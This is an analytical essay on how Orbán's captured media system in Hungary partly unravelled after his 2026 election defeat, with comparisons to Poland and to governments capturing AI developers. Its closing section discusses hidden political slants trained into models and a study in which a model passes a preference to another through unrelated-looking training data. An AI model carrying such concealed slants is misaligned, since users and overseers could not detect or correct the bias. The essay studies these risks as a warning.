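From late 2022 the European Union withheld large sums from Hungary, mainly over corruption and judicial independence. Polyák puts the total at €20 billion to €30 billion and calls the freeze right but very late. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion, saying that Hungary had met its conditions on the courts. The release came a day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine, and many took the timing as a sign that a government could also bargain for frozen funds.

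The EU funding freeze did not restore the independence of any captured newspaper while Orbán was in power. Polyák thinks it contributed to Orbán's defeat. This is plausible because the economy was stagnating, but the effect is hard to measure. The freeze had a clearer effect on his successor. On 23 June 2026, the new parliament passed both a package of laws to release the money and a reform of public media, according to Pester Lloyd's *Parlament beschließt EU-Fonds-Gesetze und Medienreform* (2026).

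The European Media Freedom Act, most of which took effect in August 2025, directly targets the methods of media capture. Governments must distribute state advertising by published and objective criteria, give public broadcasters stable funding, and make media ownership transparent. Orbán's government challenged the Act in the EU's highest court and, according to Nemeth, failed to put it into practice. The Act had been in force for only eight months when he lost the election. The Commission usually enforces such laws by suing, and its case over Klubrádió took about five years to produce a ruling. So far the Act has been more useful to reformers, who cite its articles when they tell the new government what to change.

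Neither instrument could do much to protect an American developer, because Washington receives no EU money and isn't bound by EU law. They could help Mistral if a future French government put pressure on it, although the Media Freedom Act was written for media companies and doesn't clearly cover a chatbot.

### Could a developer move abroad?

Other institutions have escaped by leaving the country. The Central European University moved most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna after a 2017 law made it impossible to offer its American degrees in Hungary. Its main assets were its staff, its name and an endowment, all of which it could take abroad.

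Much of what an AI developer needs can't be moved abroad. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that the United States hosted about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked. American chips abroad remain subject to American export rules, so Washington could also obstruct a developer that rebuilt in Canada or the Gulf. Registering the company elsewhere wouldn't achieve much either. US tax law still treats a company that moves its headquarters abroad as American if its old shareholders own 80 per cent or more of the new company.

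Copying the weights takes only hours, but sending them abroad could be illegal. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, but Lutnick's letter of June 2026 showed that the Commerce Department could impose a similar control on one company within a day. Such an order might not survive in court, but a company couldn't safely export its weights before a ruling.

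A developer could prepare, as Discovery did with its Dutch licence, by keeping a copy of its weights abroad with enough staff to run them. This would also give thieves and foreign governments a second target, and an administration could fairly ask why a company with a dangerous model needed a copy overseas. People are easier to move than weights. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and no law stops American engineers from resigning to join it. But engineers who leave can't take the weights with them, so they would start some way behind and still need chips.

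### American states as a counterweight

A developer that stays in the country can look for allies among the states. The president's opponents will nearly always control some of them, whichever party holds the presidency. California and Delaware already supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety rules and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. States also buy a lot of software, so a group of them could keep buying from a company that the federal government had blacklisted.

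This helps more against informal pressure than against formal orders. A governor can't suspend an export control or a priority order under the Defense Production Act, because valid federal law overrides state law. State officials also have their own political aims, as Missouri's letters about Trump's ranking showed, and a developer could face a president and a governor who want opposite answers.

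In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and some proposals in Congress would override those laws. Companies reasonably object to complying with fifty different sets of rules. A narrower federal law could set national rules for safety testing while leaving states their powers to prosecute fraud, oversee charities and protect whistleblowers.

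### What collapsed in Hungary, and what did not

Magyar's Tisza party won two thirds of the seats in parliament on 12 April 2026, and much of Orbán's media system gave way before the new government had passed a single law:

| Part of the system | What changed | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| News at TV2 and Index | TV2 dismissed its news director and dropped its main bulletin, and Index removed its editor | The election result |
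| State television and the news agency MTI | Coverage became more balanced within a week, and MTI's staff revolted against their news director | The election result |
| Regional newspapers | Most county dailies became weeklies, and about 200 more people faced dismissal | The end of favourable state advertising |
| Management of public media and the media regulator | New governing bodies, and a new head of the regulator | A law passed on 23 June |
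| Sovereignty Protection Office | Abolished on 30 June | A law |
| Ownership of TV2 and Index | Still with businessmen close to Orbán, as far as outsiders can tell | Nothing had changed it by late 2026 |

Reuters' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026) describes the first weeks after the defeat. TV2's owner blamed the "erosion of its brand" for the end of the bulletin. Index admitted that a document it had published as Tisza's secret tax plan wasn't the party's plan. In all likelihood nobody ordered these changes. Managers who had spent years guessing what Orbán wanted now had to guess what Magyar, their advertisers and their viewers wanted, so anticipatory compliance reversed direction.

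The regional papers declined because few of them had been viable businesses. atlatszo.hu's *Állami milliárdok nélkül durván veszteséges lett volna a Mediaworks* (2026) calculates that TV2 and the papers' publisher, Mediaworks, which is part of the pro-government foundation created in 2018, would both have made heavy losses without state money. Only three county papers still came out daily from August, according to Népszava's *Folytatódik a Mediaworks leépítése, újabb 200 embert küldhetnek el* (2026). *Magyar Nemzet*, which Orbán's allies had revived after Simicska closed it, also became a weekly. Many small towns lost what remained of their daily newspaper, and the independent outlets have not yet replaced it.

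The outlets with large audiences survived under much the same owners. A trust still hides TV2's real owner, according to Portfolio's *Változás jön a TV2 tulajdonosi körében* (2026). In September Miklós Vaszily, a media manager long associated with Lőrinc Mészáros, took full control of the company that owns Index. The company then made András Hont, a pro-Orbán commentator, Index's chief executive. In *Honttal Orbán azt üzeni*, Rényi (2026) takes this as a sign that Orbán is again directing the media that remain loyal to him. Rényi writes for 444.hu, a competitor of Index, so his reading of the motive may be biased.

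Polyák, once a critic of the Media Council, is now its chairman. On 4 December, Magyar Hírlap's *Átfogó médiatörvény-módosításra készül a kulturális tárca és a médiatanács* (2026) reported that the council and the culture ministry would draft a complete revision of the media law and consult widely on it. A month earlier, there were still no rules for distributing state advertising fairly, according to Komarova's *Hungary* (2026), which describes a visit by a group of international press freedom organisations.

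### Worries about the new government's methods

The June media law passed quickly and, CPJ notes, without meaningful public consultation. On 7 July the public broadcaster suspended its news, and some channels displayed an apology for years of lying. Few people missed the old bulletins, but a government could use the same power for bad reasons. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) points out that the reform writes the broadcaster's independence into law while centralising control over it.

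The sharpest dispute concerned President Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán's party had elected. On 13 July parliament ended his term with a one-sentence provision in the 17th amendment to the constitution. Magyar's party had promised this in its manifesto, and many lawyers agreed that Sulyok had failed to defend the constitution. ConstitutionNet's *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* accepts that his removal could be justified, but criticises the government for giving almost no reasons beyond an "extraordinary authorisation by the voters".

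The constitution already provided for impeachment, which would have let Sulyok defend himself. Ara's *Is the express democratization in Hungary stalling?* reports that the public had five days to comment and that Amnesty International called the chosen route "typical of Fidesz", Orbán's party. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) made the same comparison. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a rights group, wanted officials who had dismantled the rule of law to go, but it advised patience because those officials could use any procedural errors to obstruct efforts to restore it. Courthouse News reports that Fidesz's parliamentary leader called the amendment the "beginning of tyranny".

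Supporters reply that the same amendment limits the government's own majority. As OSW, a Polish research centre, summarises their case, the Constitutional Court regains the right to choose its president and to review budget and tax laws, and judges get more say over who leads the judiciary. This differs from 2010, when Orbán used his two-thirds majority to reduce such checks. But Sulyok's removal still fails two of the tests for telling regulation from partisan control, because it was aimed at one person and gave him no hearing. His successor, András Baka, was himself removed early as head of the Supreme Court through a constitutional change by Orbán's majority, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that this had violated his rights.

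The proposed return of the advertising tax, which Orbán's parliament had cut to zero in 2019, is a smaller but more useful test. The tax could hurt the independent outlets that survived his rule, and the new Media Council publicly opposed it. It is a good sign that the council disagreed with the government that had just appointed it, particularly if the government listens.

### Why Poland took longer

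Magyar said he was drawing on Poland's example when he promised to suspend state news. But Donald Tusk's government, which took office in December 2023, had far less power. Its coalition held 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house, well short of the number needed to override President Duda's vetoes.

On 20 December 2023 Poland's culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, dismissed the managers of the public broadcaster TVP, using the state's rights as sole shareholder. TVP's news channel went off the air the same day, while opposition MPs occupied the building. A 2016 law had given the power to appoint TVP's managers to a council that Law and Justice dominated. The government argued that this law was unconstitutional, and courts and lawyers disagreed about whether that justified ignoring it.

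Three days later Duda vetoed about €700 million in funding for public media. Sienkiewicz responded by putting the companies into liquidation, which let him appoint people to run them without a new law. TVP gained a more balanced news programme, though critics considered it too favourable to Tusk, and the company was still formally in liquidation in 2025. The presidential veto power, which had saved TVN in 2021, also blocked a lasting repair of TVP.

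Changing the leadership of Poland's regional press required no new law. In 2021 the state-controlled oil company Orlen bought Polska Press, which published 20 of the country's 24 regional dailies, from its German owner and replaced many of the editors. After the change of government, Orlen's new management replaced the publisher's managers and several editors. A year later Orlen still owned the newspapers, so the next government could make similar changes.

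An unchecked majority let Orbán capture more of the media than Law and Justice did, and later let Magyar undo more of that capture by law. American presidents seldom have such majorities, but most of the powers they could use to pressure AI developers don't require a new law. A new president could cancel an export order or a blacklisting on the first day, but later presidents would still have the underlying powers unless Congress took them away.

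### Undoing the capture of an AI developer

Nobody has yet freed an AI developer from partisan control, so any comparison with Hungary is partly conjecture. Some of the work would be easier than rebuilding a newsroom. New managers could delete a biased system instruction in minutes, or restore an older version of the model if the company had kept one.

Partisan ownership would probably be harder to undo. Cutting off state advertising ruined Mediaworks because it had little other income. A captured developer with millions of private customers would be more like TV2 or Index, which outlived the government that favoured them and whose owners still seem loyal to it. A new government might have to leave such an owner in place or force a sale using the same powers it had criticised.

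Users' records would also outlast the government that collected them. Hungary began putting its communist secret police files online only in November 2026, more than 35 years after that regime fell. Party loyalists or private firms could keep copies of chatbot conversations or of a model's weights, and a new government could never be sure it had found them all.

Hidden changes to a model are a more speculative danger. Hungarians could see what TV2 broadcast, but a new government would have to discover what its predecessor had trained a model to do, perhaps after the developer's managers had deleted the records. A political slant might also spread, because developers use existing models to help train new ones. Researchers working with Anthropic showed in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference to another through training data that look unrelated to that preference, if both models start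 from the same base. Nobody knows whether such a slant would survive several generations of ordinary training.

MTI's staff could revolt because the agency still needed them. If AI systems wrote most of the news or did most of a ministry's work, there might be few people left who could change sides after an election or testify about what they had been told to do. This is conjecture, as no government has reached that degree of automation.

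All these repairs depend on the ruling party still being able to lose an election. Orbán lost to a former insider, and a party able to search its officials' conversations with a chatbot might spot the next defector early. It is far from certain that this would keep the party in power, because someone planning to defect can avoid the chatbot. Orbán also lost by a landslide even though, according to CPJ, Pegasus spyware had been used against Hungarian journalists during his rule.
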